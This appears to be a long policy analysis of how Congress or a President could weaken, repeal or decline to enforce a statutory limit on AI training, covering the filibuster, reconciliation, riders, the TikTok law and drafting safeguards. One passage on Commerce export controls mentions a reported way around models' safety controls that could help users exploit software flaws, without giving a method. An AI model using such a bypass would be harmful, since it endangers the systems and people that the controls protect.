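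This would change fairly little for a partisan repeal of an AI limit. Opponents would get one chance to filibuster instead of two, but they would still need only 41 votes. A repeal with some support in both parties, however, might qualify for the simple-majority procedure. Roll Call's *‘Save the Senate’?* (2026) describes that procedure as meant for "robustly bipartisan" bills, and whether a repeal qualified would depend on how many minority votes that required. The AI industry has allies in both parties, so a low requirement could expose the example statute to a repeal that most Democrats opposed. The same procedure could help an amendment to update the computation threshold.

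The plan needs 67 votes because it would change the text of the rules through the regular procedure. Its sponsors want a vote before Daines leaves. According to Roll Call, the plan is unlikely to succeed soon.

### Forecasts

Jonathan Bernstein, a political scientist who writes about Congress, expects the filibuster to end if Democrats win the presidency in 2028. According to Political Wire's *The End of the Filibuster* (2026), he thinks abolition requires one party to control the whole government with a Senate majority in the mid-50s, large enough to lose some votes on a rule change but too small to reach 60. He calls 56 "just about the perfect number."

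Recent history fits this well. The three unified governments since 2013 had Senate majorities of between 50 and 53 seats, and none had the votes to end the legislative filibuster. The year 2010 fits less well, because Democrats held the presidency, the House and 59 Senate seats for most of the year and still left the filibuster alone. But neither party had yet used the nuclear option on nominations, and far fewer Democrats wanted it then than now.

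Sarah Binder, who studies Congress at the Brookings Institution, said a few years ago that it might be only a matter of time before the Senate gave up the filibuster for bills. She pointed to the changes the Senate had made for nominations and never reversed. "It's hard to put the toothpaste back in the tube," she said, in a comment that Jewish World Review repeated in July. That history is a good reason to expect that abolition would be permanent, but it is weaker evidence of when abolition will happen. The Senate has kept the filibuster for bills in the 13 years since the first change.

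The main argument that the threshold will survive is that too few senators would vote to end it. Thune's party refused to do so in 2026 under heavy pressure, and at least four Democrats say they would refuse in 2027. Leaders who dislike the rule have repeatedly lacked the last few votes. Roll Call describes norms and traditions as still powerful in the Senate. But Manchin and Sinema have left, and a new Democratic President with a blocked agenda would put far more pressure on the remaining holdouts than they face now.

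Bernstein's forecast seems more persuasive, but it depends on an election two years away. As an illustration, a 50% chance of Democrats winning the presidency and a 70% chance of their then ending the threshold would mean about a 35% chance of abolition in 2029 or 2030. This suggests that a limit on AI meant to last ten years should not depend on the threshold, even though the threshold will probably still be in place in 2028.

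Some people doubt that losing the 60-vote threshold would make policy less stable. The columnist Jason Willick, as summarised in AlterNet's *Trump's governing style makes nuking the filibuster necessary*, has become more open to abolishing the filibuster because he thinks it no longer provides the stability its defenders promise. Presidents now reverse each other's policies anyway, and Willick would prefer them to do it through Congress, after a debate. This fairly describes what happened to Biden's order on AI, but it is less true of statutes, most of which have outlasted these changes of President.

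Abolishing the filibuster would not immediately put a limit on AI at risk, either. Suppose Congress passes the example statute in 2027, and Democrats later defend it while Republicans attack it. If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028 and the Senate then ends the filibuster, that President could veto a repeal until January 2033. The statute would be in danger if Republicans then won the presidency and both chambers in 2032, because they would inherit a Senate in which 51 votes were already enough to pass a repeal. If a Republican wins the presidency in 2028, Democrats will probably still hold the Senate until 2031 and can keep a repeal off the floor. A Republican majority elected in 2030 would then have to decide whether repealing the statute was worth ending the filibuster.

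## How Congress can undo a statute with a simple majority

A majority that wants to weaken the example statute may not need 60 votes or an end to the filibuster. Reconciliation lets 51 senators change the parts of a law that raise or spend money, and the Congressional Review Act lets them cancel an agency's recent rules. Annual spending and defence bills still need 60 votes, but senators are reluctant to block them, so a clause that would fail on its own can pass as part of one. The President can still veto any of these bills.

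### The Byrd rule

In 1985 Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia complained that a reconciliation bill contained 122 items that did not belong in it. Committees were using such bills to pass unrelated proposals because nobody could filibuster them. The Senate adopted Byrd's remedy by a vote of 96 to 0, and Congress made it permanent in 1990.

The Byrd rule lets any senator object that part of a reconciliation bill is extraneous. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate’s Byrd Rule* (2025) sets out six tests. A provision is extraneous if it changes neither spending nor revenue, falls outside the jurisdiction of the committee that proposed it, or alters Social Security. It is also extraneous if it adds to deficits beyond the years the bill covers without an offset, or if it costs money when its committee has missed its budget target. The sixth test, which causes the hardest disputes,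 excludes a provision whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its other effects.

If the objection succeeds, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill continues. Sixty senators can vote to waive the rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022), 73 of the 83 objections raised by then had succeeded at least in part, and the Senate had rejected 60 of 69 motions to waive. Many disputes end before the floor debate, because the parliamentarian reviews drafts in advance and sponsors rewrite whatever is likely to fail.

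A provision can fail the "merely incidental" test however large its effect on the budget. R Street Institute's *Limits of Budget Reconciliation Under the Byrd Rule's "Merely Incidental" Test* gives the example of the Affordable Care Act's requirements that people have insurance and that larger employers offer it. Repealing both would have saved about $147 billion over ten years, but the parliamentarian advised that the effect on policy outweighed the savings. Cutting the penalty for individuals to zero was acceptable, which R Street compares to keeping a speed limit but abolishing the tickets.

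Direct effects on the budget also count for more than indirect ones. Congress can usually use a budget bill to change a tax or attach conditions to a grant, but a direct order to private companies is much harder to include, even if it would eventually affect tax receipts. Provisions on immigration status and criminal law are especially hard to include.

The rule depends on the presiding officer, whose decision on an objection takes 60 votes to overturn, whichever way it goes. A Vice President in the chair could ignore the parliamentarian's advice and allow a full repeal of the example statute, and the statute's defenders would then need 60 votes to remove the repeal from the bill. In 2021 some Democrats urged Vice President Kamala Harris to overrule the parliamentarian in this way to pass a higher minimum wage, but the White House refused.

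### What a budget bill could reach

The bare prohibition in the example statute is an order to private companies, so it would probably be safe. Repealing it might raise more tax revenue if AI companies grew faster, but that would depend on what the companies did after the repeal.

In the nearest precedent, Republicans tried in June 2025 to use reconciliation to end the National Firearms Act of 1934's registration requirement for silencers and short-barrelled rifles and its $200 tax on each transfer. The parliamentarian advised that this would need 60 votes, according to the Senate Budget Committee's *More Provisions Violate Byrd Rule in Republicans’ “One Big, Beautiful Bill”* (2025). Congress then cut the tax to zero but kept the registration requirement and the felony penalties for violating it.

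Fines are much easier to remove by simple majority. The budget law of July 2025 set the maximum civil penalty for missing federal fuel economy standards at $0. Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*, a law firm's summary, points out that the statute and its regulations otherwise remain in place. If the example statute relied only on fines, 51 senators could cut those to $0 too. Prison terms for executives, or courts' power to halt a training run, would be harder to remove this way.

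A later ruling on the gun law matters to anyone drafting a licence requirement. The Supreme Court had upheld the National Firearms Act in 1937 under Congress's power to tax. In August 2026 a federal trial judge in Texas, James Wesley Hendrix, ruled that this power could no longer support registration of untaxed weapons. Machine guns, which are still taxed, were unaffected (Halbrook 2026, *$0 Tax Left NFA with No Constitutional Basis*). The judge also rejected the government's fallback argument that Congress's power over interstate commerce supported registration, according to Gun Talk's *Federal Court Strikes Down NFA Registration for Suppressors and Short-Barreled Firearms*.

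The majority had failed to repeal the registration requirement through reconciliation, but a tax cut in the same bill gave the requirement's opponents a way to defeat it in court. A letter released by the Office of Senator Daines (2026) urged the Justice Department not to appeal. One trial judge's ruling is a modest precedent, and in 2021 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to the Affordable Care Act, brought after its penalty fell to zero, because the challengers lacked standing. Still, the drafters of the example statute would be wise to base it on the commerce power and include evidence that companies sell AI models across state lines. The licence requirement should then survive even if a later Congress abolished the licence fee.

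A majority might prefer to target the licensing office. Two rulings from June 2025 suggest that reconciliation can shrink an agency more easily than it can close one. Bloomberg Government's *GOP Plan to Ax US Audit Board Fails With Senate Parliamentarian* (2025) reports that Republicans could not use the budget bill to abolish the board that oversees company auditors. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap that was 12% of a fixed base. Republicans could not cut that cap to zero either. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senate Republicans get parliamentarian's approval to slash CFPB funding* (2025) explains that the parliamentarian did accept a cut to 6.5%.

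The example statute's office has no permanent funding for a budget bill to cut, but its supporters could use reconciliation to give it some. In early 2026 Senate Democrats withheld annual funding for immigration enforcement after two US citizens were shot dead during operations in Minneapolis. Republicans responded by putting nearly $70 billion into a reconciliation bill, enough to fund the immigration agencies for three years. The bill passed the House by 214 votes to 212 (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump signs bill giving nearly $70B to his immigration enforcement agenda*).

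The drafting has to be careful. The parliamentarian objected that an early version funded activities outside the committee's jurisdiction, according to the Senate Budget Committee's *Senate Parliamentarian Advises Byrd Rule Violations in Republicans’ ICE and Border Patrol*. But a majority that favoured AI restraint could plausibly give the licensing office enough money to last past the next presidential election. A later majority would have to pass a law to take back any money the office had not yet committed, though it could also use reconciliation to do so.

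### The clean-energy credits

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 is a good test of how long a policy lasts when it depends on the budget. Democrats passed it through reconciliation, and Vice President Harris broke a tie in the Senate. It created or expanded 20 tax credits for clean energy and efficiency, and the reconciliation law of July 2025 cut many of them back. The table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) and its second part. The savings estimates cover the years through 2033 or 2034.

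| Tax credit | Change in 2025 | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| New electric cars for individuals | Ended after September 2025 | $77.8 billion |
| Electric vehicles for businesses | Ended after September 2025 | $104.5 billion |
| Solar panels and similar equipment at home | Ended after 2025 | $77.4 billion |
| New clean power plants | Early deadlines for wind and solar; most others keep full credits if construction starts before 2033 | $152.2 billion |
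| Factories making clean-energy parts | Cut by about half | $48.8 billion |
| Clean hydrogen | Construction must start before 2028 instead of 2033 | $5.9 billion |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept, with limits on foreign involvement | None |
| Carbon capture | Kept, with larger payments for reused carbon | Costs $10.9 billion more |

Congress also extended a credit for clean fuels by two years, to the end of 2029. Wind and solar projects now have to start construction before 5 July 2026 or start producing power before 2028. Projects that started construction before 2025 can still claim the older credits.

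The credits that went directly to consumers did worst. Nearly 488,000 people claimed the credit for new electric cars in 2023, but someone who has already bought a car has little reason to fight for the next buyer's discount. A company that owns a nuclear plant can claim its credit every year, so it has a lasting reason to defend it. This fits the argument that organised support protects laws, but wind and solar developers were organised too, and they lost much of what they had because Republicans preferred nuclear power and carbon capture.

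With only 51 Senate votes, Congress could use reconciliation to create a tax credit for companies that kept their training runs below a limit. But another 51 votes could end the credit, since, as R Street puts it, "anything that can be done through reconciliation can be undone through it." The electric car credit lasted only about three years after the 2022 act.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

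In 2025 Republicans tried to use the same budget law to preempt, or override, state AI laws. The House version would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The ban exempted only general laws that did not single out AI and laws meant to help AI spread (Kohler 2025, *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?*).

The House text directly commanded the states and would probably have failed the Byrd rule. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money. At first, states that did not comply risked losing their shares of a $42 billion programme that Congress had funded in 2021. StateScoop reported that Cruz limited the condition to $500 million of new money after the parliamentarian asked for changes. The parliamentarian then found that it satisfied the rule, according to Reason.

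The change made the moratorium much weaker, because a state could keep its AI laws by giving up its share of the $500 million, and a large state might well have done so. Even so, 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the proposal, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had been negotiating with Cruz over a five-year version of the moratorium, with exceptions for laws such as those protecting children online. She then abandoned the deal, and she and the Democrat Maria Cantwell proposed removing the moratorium. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

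That total exaggerates the opposition. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that once the deal had collapsed, Cruz offered to accept the amendment by voice vote, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one. Senators who had supported the moratorium had little reason left to vote for it. Better evidence of the moratorium's weakness is that Cruz could not hold a simple majority for a version the parliamentarian had approved.

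Supporters of the example statute could use this technique more easily than its opponents, because a condition on a grant cannot lift a federal prohibition. If Congress offered tax credits for new data centres, it could require companies that claimed them to respect a limit on training. The Inflation Reduction Act did something similar when it tied larger credits to paying workers the prevailing wage, and that condition survived a challenge under the Byrd rule. But a company rich enough to do without the credits could ignore the limit.

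### Cancelling an agency's rules

Most regulatory statutes leave an agency to fill in the details through rules. The example statute sets the computation limit itself, but the licensing office would still have to decide what a company must submit, which safety tests it must pass, and how long a licence lasts. Congress could overturn those rules with a simple majority under the Congressional Review Act.

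An agency must send each new rule to Congress before it can take effect. Members then have 60 days to introduce a resolution of disapproval, not counting breaks of more than three days. If a Senate committee has not acted after 20 days, 30 senators can force the resolution out of committee. The Senate debates it for at most ten hours and needs only a simple majority to pass it. The House has no special procedure, but a majority there can pass the resolution under the ordinary rules. The resolution then goes to the President, like any bill.

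Presidents rarely want to cancel their own agencies' rules, so the act has mattered most after a change of party in the White House. If a rule reaches Congress too late in a session, Congress gets a new period to reject it in the next session, so a new Congress and President can cancel rules from the last months of the old administration. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had cancelled 20 rules by November 2021: one in 2001, 16 in 2017 and 2018, and three in 2021.

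A cancelled rule is treated as if it had never taken effect. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2020) explains that the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same form" unless a later law specifically authorises it. The act doesn't define that phrase, and it bars courts from reviewing determinations made under the act. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Review Act Issues for the 117th Congress* lists two rules that agencies issued to replace cancelled ones, one from the Labor Department in 2019 and one from the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021.

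Suppose the licensing office published its application rules three months before a President who opposed the statute took office. If that President's party controlled Congress, it could cancel the rules with 51 Senate votes. The prohibition would remain, but the office would have no settled way to grant licences and would not know how different new rules had to be from the cancelled ones. Companies would then have a strong case for asking Congress to drop the whole system.

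The drafters could reduce this risk by writing the basic application procedure into the statute, because the Congressional Review Act applies only to agency rules. They could also set an early deadline for the remaining rules, so that the period for cancelling them ends long before the next presidential election.

That protection has a drawback if it makes the computation limit harder to update. If Congress let the office change the limit by rule, and the office lowered it from 100 units of computation to 50, Congress could cancel the change. It would then be unclear whether the office could later choose 60. A majority that favoured strict limits could also use the act to cancel a rule raising the limit to 200, provided the President agreed.

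The act would not normally cover individual licences, because a decision about one company is not usually a rule. The Senate's votes on California's vehicle waivers in May 2025 make that less certain.

### Withheld money and spending riders

The annual spending bills are a more routine threat to the licensing office. Opponents who control a chamber can leave the office's money out of the spending bill without having to pass a separate bill against it. Its supporters then have to decide whether to block funding for many other agencies to get the money back. When Congress can't agree on new spending bills, it often temporarily extends the previous year's funding. That would keep the office open, but its budget might be too small if applications were growing quickly.

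Opponents can also add a rider, a clause in a spending bill that forbids an agency from spending money on a particular purpose. A rider normally expires with the bill, but Congress can renew it every year, and some have lasted for decades.

Federal law forbids people with felony convictions to own guns but lets them apply for an exception. In 1992 Congress barred the bureau that handled these applications from spending money on those from individuals, and Congress kept renewing the bar. Thomas Bean, a former gun dealer, asked a court to grant him an exception instead. In *United States v. Bean* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the court had no power to do so, because the bureau had never refused his application. The prohibition stayed in force, but individuals could no longer get an exception from the bureau.

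A similar rider on AI licences would leave companies with a ban and no way to get permission, which is the opposite of what most opponents of the example statute would want. They would do better to copy a rider on medical marijuana. Since December 2014, Congress has repeatedly barred the Justice Department from spending money to prevent states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit ruled that defendants who had fully complied with state law could use the rider to stop their prosecutions, even though federal law still prohibited the drug.

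A rider forbidding the government to enforce the training limit could therefore suspend much of the statute without changing its text. But companies that relied on the rider would be taking a risk. The Ninth Circuit warned that Congress could restore the funding and that prosecutors could then bring charges over conduct that took place while the rider was in force, if the statute of limitations had not run out. A developer planning a very expensive training run might want something more permanent.

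### The annual defence bill

Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than six decades, and its members try hard to keep doing so. The bill is therefore useful for passing changes that could not get 60 votes alone. Congress used it this way in 2003 to repeal the ban on research into small nuclear weapons. Unlike a spending rider, a change made in this bill can be permanent.

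After the moratorium failed, Republican leaders tried in November 2025 to add preemption of state AI laws to the next defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress passed the bill in December without that language, and President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal move towards preemption since December.

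The bill needs wide support, which limits what its sponsors can put in it. A small or obscure change may survive because neither party will risk the whole bill over it, but the leaders have reason to remove a change that provokes strong opposition. A full repeal of a well-known limit on AI would probably meet the same opposition as preemption did. A paragraph exempting training runs for military use would be easier to pass, and companies with defence contracts might be able to claim the exemption for much of their work.

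## Whether a statute still on the books binds a later President

Riders, budget bills and defence bills all require Congress to pass something. A President who disliked the example statute could stop enforcing it without changing its text. The clearest recent case is the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business. With the President's encouragement, companies kept providing TikTok for a year after the law forbade it, and none has paid a penalty.

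### Who can demand enforcement

The Constitution requires the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed." But no administration can pursue every violation, so courts leave most enforcement decisions to the executive branch. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners challenged the Food and Drug Administration's refusal to act on their claim that using certain drugs for lethal injection broke federal drug law. The Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

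Congress can rebut that presumption. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency’s Discretion* explains that a court may review an agency's decision if the statute limits the agency's discretion and sets meaningful standards for judging it. The Court also left open the possibility of review when an agency adopts a policy "so extreme as to amount to an abdication of its statutory responsibilities."

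A President can have a legal duty that no court will enforce, because a lawsuit requires someone with standing, which means a concrete injury that a court could remedy. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states challenged Biden administration guidelines that focused immigration arrests on people who threatened national security, public safety or the border. The law provided that officials "shall detain" certain immigrants, but eight Justices agreed that the states had no standing. The majority took no view on whether the administration was obeying the law. Welty (2023), in *United States v. Texas and Discretion in Arrest and Prosecution*, notes that the Court reserved judgment on an "extreme case of non-enforcement," but thinks the decision makes any such challenge hard to win.

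### The TikTok law

In April 2024 the House passed the TikTok law by 360 votes to 58, and the Senate approved it by 79 to 18 as part of a larger package. Its supporters feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok to collect data on 170 million Americans or to manipulate what they saw.

From 19 January 2025, the law prohibited app stores and hosting services from distributing or maintaining TikTok unless its owner, ByteDance, completed a "qualified divestiture". Chinese owners had to end up with less than 20% of the new business, which could have no operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos. According to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), violators risked penalties of up to $5,000 per user, or as much as $850 billion across all American users. Only the Attorney General could enforce the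 law.

The President could postpone the deadline by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, a day after the outgoing Biden administration announced that it would leave enforcement to its successor. Even so, the law worked at first. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores, and Oracle and Akamai stopped supplying it with computing services. Within hours Donald Trump, who would take office the next day, promised to protect companies that restored the service, and Oracle and Akamai did so.

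Trump then suspended enforcement five times. The White House's *Executive Order 14352* (2025), the last of the five orders, lists the earlier ones.

| Order signed | Enforcement suspended until |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

Trump did not use the 90-day extension. No sale was under way in January 2025, so he would have had to make a false certification to use it. Brookings' *The TikTok ban that wasn't* describes his promises not to enforce the law as an easier substitute.

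Apple and Google were more cautious than Oracle and Akamai, and restored the app only on 13 February, after the Justice Department gave them assurances. 9to5Mac's *This is the letter Donald Trump sent Apple* (2025) reproduces an April letter in which Attorney General Pam Bondi told Apple that it had "committed no violation" and that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" against it. Nine other companies received similar letters. Bondi reasoned that a sudden shutdown would interfere with the President's duties in foreign affairs, and that the law was "properly read not to infringe upon" his powers in that area.

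The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who had supported the TikTok law from the start, found Bondi's theory indefensible. *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (Rozenshtein, 2025) points out that courts read such exceptions into a statute only when its wording is ambiguous, and this one set out exactly how a President could delay it. The Supreme Court has let a President disregard a statute on foreign affairs, but that ruling was confined to the power to recognise foreign borders and governments. Rozenshtein's criticism seems right, but no court has ruled on Bondi's theory. A President negotiating with China over AI could apply the same theory to a limit on training.

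Congress did little to defend its own law, though a few senators from both parties objected. Rozenshtein (2025) complains in *Lessons Learned From the TikTok Saga* that by November 2025 Congress had held no hearings on whether the suspensions were legal. He thinks Republicans were afraid to confront Trump and Democrats were afraid to anger young voters who used the app. The House had passed the law by more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but suspending enforcement required no new vote.

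### What the TikTok law achieved

The sale closed on 22 January 2026, a year after the deadline and a day before the last suspension ended. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX together took 45% of the new American company. ByteDance kept 19.9%.

It is doubtful whether this satisfied the law. The new company licenses ByteDance's algorithm and retrains it on American data. In *A TikTok ‘Deal’?*, Klonick and Rozenshtein (2025) thought a complete, one-time transfer of the code would probably comply. But if ByteDance kept supplying updates, or could refuse to renew the licence, it would still have an operational relationship with the new company. They also warned that the public might never see the agreement.

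The gain in security may also have been small. *Five Takeaways From the TikTok Deal* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, says that safeguards TikTok had offered in 2022 were probably sufficient. Gordon (2026) writes in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that the final arrangement looks much like one ByteDance proposed years earlier.

Still, the 2024 law produced a change of majority ownership. Trump had tried to force a sale by executive order in 2020, but a court blocked one of the two orders before it took effect. ByteDance's stake ended up just below the 20% limit, which suggests that the negotiators followed the law's text even though nobody was enforcing it.

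The executive branch can also weaken a law less openly, by interpreting it narrowly. An older statute bans TikTok from federal government devices, along with any successor app "developed or provided by" ByteDance or an entity that ByteDance owns. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) reports that government lawyers decided in July that the ban no longer applied after the sale. They could reasonably argue that ByteDance, with a 19.9% stake, does not own the company. That argument is weaker against the rest of the wording, because the statute names TikTok itself and ByteDance developed the app.

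### Liability and the courts

The companies that relied on Trump's promises may still face penalties. The government has five years to seek penalties for a violation, so an administration that took office in January 2029 could pursue the first violations until January 2030 and the last until January 2031.

*Trump's TikTok Executive Order and the Limits of Executive Non-Enforcement* (Rozenshtein 2025) explains why a promise not to prosecute might not protect those who rely on it. Courts sometimes excuse people who broke the law because an official told them their conduct was legal. In 1959, for example, the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer questions after officials led them to believe they had that right. But courts have rarely excused people who relied only on a promise not to prosecute, because doing so would let a President suspend any law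 by making such promises.

Bondi tried to fit her letters into the first category by declaring that there had been no violation. The companies would still have to show that they reasonably believed this, which would be hard because they had excellent lawyers and had cut TikTok off when the ban began. Trump's orders also stated that they created no enforceable rights.

So companies can still face penalties under a statute after the President who ignored it has left office. That threat kept TikTok out of two app stores for more than three weeks, but it did not deter any company for long. The companies may have doubted that any President would demand hundreds of billions of dollars over an app that voters liked. A smaller penalty might have been more credible. The unpaid liability also gives the President power over the companies because, as Rozenshtein observes, they now depend on him to keep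 not enforcing the law.

Courts constrain a President more reliably when he acts without authority than when he fails to act. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a 1977 emergency powers law did not authorise the President's tariffs. Many importers had standing to challenge the tariffs because the tariffs cost them money.

An enforcement action that has already produced a court order is also harder to abandon. In 2019 TikTok's predecessor, Musical.ly, settled a case about collecting data on children, and a court approved the settlement. The Justice Department later asked a federal judge in California to end the settlement. Law360's *'So What?'* reports that the judge refused to end it on the department's request alone.

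The challenge to the TikTok suspensions has been slower. In March 2026 two software engineers who owned shares in TikTok's competitors asked a federal appeals court to declare the suspensions and the sale unlawful. A man who had lost his job at ByteDance joined them in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, the government replied that the challengers lacked standing and had sued too late, because the 90-day limit for suing ran from the September 2025 order. The court had not ruled by mid-November 2026, ten months after the sale.

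### Export controls on Fable 5

The executive can also use its discretion to impose restraints that Congress never specifically approved. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut the models down for everyone.

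The government was worried that a reported way around the models' safety controls could let users find and exploit software flaws with the models. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

Lutnick relied on a 2018 export-control act and on regulations meant to keep technology from foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of them novel. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as exporting it, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

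On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Four days later the department ended the whole directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The restriction had lasted 18 days.

The same administration had declined to enforce a January 2025 rule, written for AI, that controlled exports of model weights. It then stretched an older law to cover access to two models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing regime and criticises the government for giving Anthropic no due process. He argues that Congress should provide clear authority in advance.

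The example statute would have value even while a President refused to enforce it, because the next President could start enforcing it at once, without having to find 60 votes in the Senate. That President would also have a much stronger legal basis than Lutnick had. But in the meantime, a company could finish many large training runs and release the models.

### Drafting for an unwilling President

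Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that AI laws should keep working when the executive branch does not cooperate, just as a well-designed aircraft can still land after losing an engine. Some parts of the example statute would already work without that cooperation, and the drafters could strengthen others.

The ban on unlicensed training is self-executing, meaning it applies even if no official issues a rule or order. The TikTok law was also self-executing, and companies obeyed it until they had reason to think that nobody would punish them for violating it.

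A friendly director could approve every application, so the drafters should also write the safety conditions for a licence into the statute. A court could then cancel a licence granted without meeting those conditions, but only if someone with standing brought the case.

**Penalties.** Prison terms would be hard to remove through a budget bill, but a President can pardon federal crimes. A pardon would not cancel damages that a company owed to someone else. Under a five-year limit on enforcement, a company that trained a model illegally in 2029 would be safe before a President who served two terms left office in 2037. Under a ten-year limit, the next administration could still enforce the law against it.

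**Enforcement by states.** Trump's orders called attempts by states or private parties to enforce the TikTok law "an encroachment on the powers of the Executive," and cited the clause that let only the Attorney General enforce it. The example statute could omit that clause and expressly let state attorneys general sue, as some federal consumer protection laws do. *United States v. Texas* would be less of an obstacle because the states would be suing a company rather than asking a court to make the federal government act.

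Most state attorneys general lack the technical staff to evaluate AI systems. *AI policy must fail gracefully* suggests a federally funded network to help them, though an unwilling administration could presumably neglect the network too. A fixed limit on computation would be easier for states to enforce than a general safety standard, since they would mainly have to prove how much computation a company had used.

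Congress should also be careful about overriding state laws. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI development. It would rely on the Commerce Department to write detailed rules on safety audits and transparency. If the department did little, federal supervision would be weak and the states could not make up for it. Bullock, who supports much of the bill but not its broad override of state law, thinks the federal powers could still be useful to a later administration that took the risks more seriously.

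**Private suits** depend least on the executive, but standing limits who can bring them. A citizen with a general fear of AI would probably lack standing. A company that had obeyed the limit and lost customers to an illegally trained model would have a much better case, although it might prefer to lobby for repeal.

Employees could also help with enforcement. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would prohibit retaliation against workers who report AI dangers. If the Labor Department did not decide a worker's complaint within 180 days, the worker could take it to federal court. A hostile department could still hastily reject the complaint, but it could not block it by leaving it undecided. A similar clause in the example statute would help expose secret training runs that state officials might otherwise never hear about.

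In 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to resume work on a licence application for a nuclear waste site in Nevada, because Congress had required the commission to decide it by a deadline. The commission finished its safety review but never decided the application, because Congress had stopped funding the work.

A deadline for AI licences would mostly help applicants. A company left waiting could ask a court to order a decision, but nobody would have such an obvious injury if the office approved applications too quickly. The statute should at least provide that a missed deadline does not give the company a licence.

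A President will probably want the power to waive the limit for some training runs, for example in a military emergency. The TikTok law shows that a President might ignore a strict waiver clause. It also shows the danger of letting the President certify a company's compliance. Klonick and Rozenshtein think that app stores could use Trump's approval of the sale as a legal defence even if the sale did not meet the law's requirements.

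The example statute could limit a waiver to a single training run, require published reasons and end the waiver after 60 days. Under *Chadha*, neither the House nor the Senate could cancel a waiver on its own, but the statute could make the waiver lapse unless Congress passed a law extending it.

Each of these provisions could also lose votes for the statute. *AI policy must fail gracefully* expects Republicans to resist giving state regulators more help to bring lawsuits, and concedes that spreading authority widely can slow a good administration as well as a bad one. If the sponsors were a few votes short of 60 in the Senate, they might have to give up state enforcement to pass the limit.

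## How long a statutory limit on AI could hold

Congress had not passed a limit on AI development by early December 2026, so how long one could last depends partly on what its sponsors have to concede to pass it. The main bills of 2026 differ in which parts would expire, who could change them and which official would have to act for them to have any effect. Unlike the example statute, none of them would ban unlicensed training outright.

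### What the 2026 bills would lock in

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft in June. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The end date gave safety advocates some leverage, because the industry's allies wanted preemption more than anything else in the draft and would have needed a new law to keep it after three years.

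In July the sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its preemption clause is narrower, covering state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, but the clause has no end date. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. If a later administration neglected the federal requirements, those states could not bring back their own.

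They could sue under the federal act instead, for penalties of up to $1 million a day. But if the U.S. Attorney General then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop, and it could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding resolution on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a company might therefore sue it and settle cheaply.

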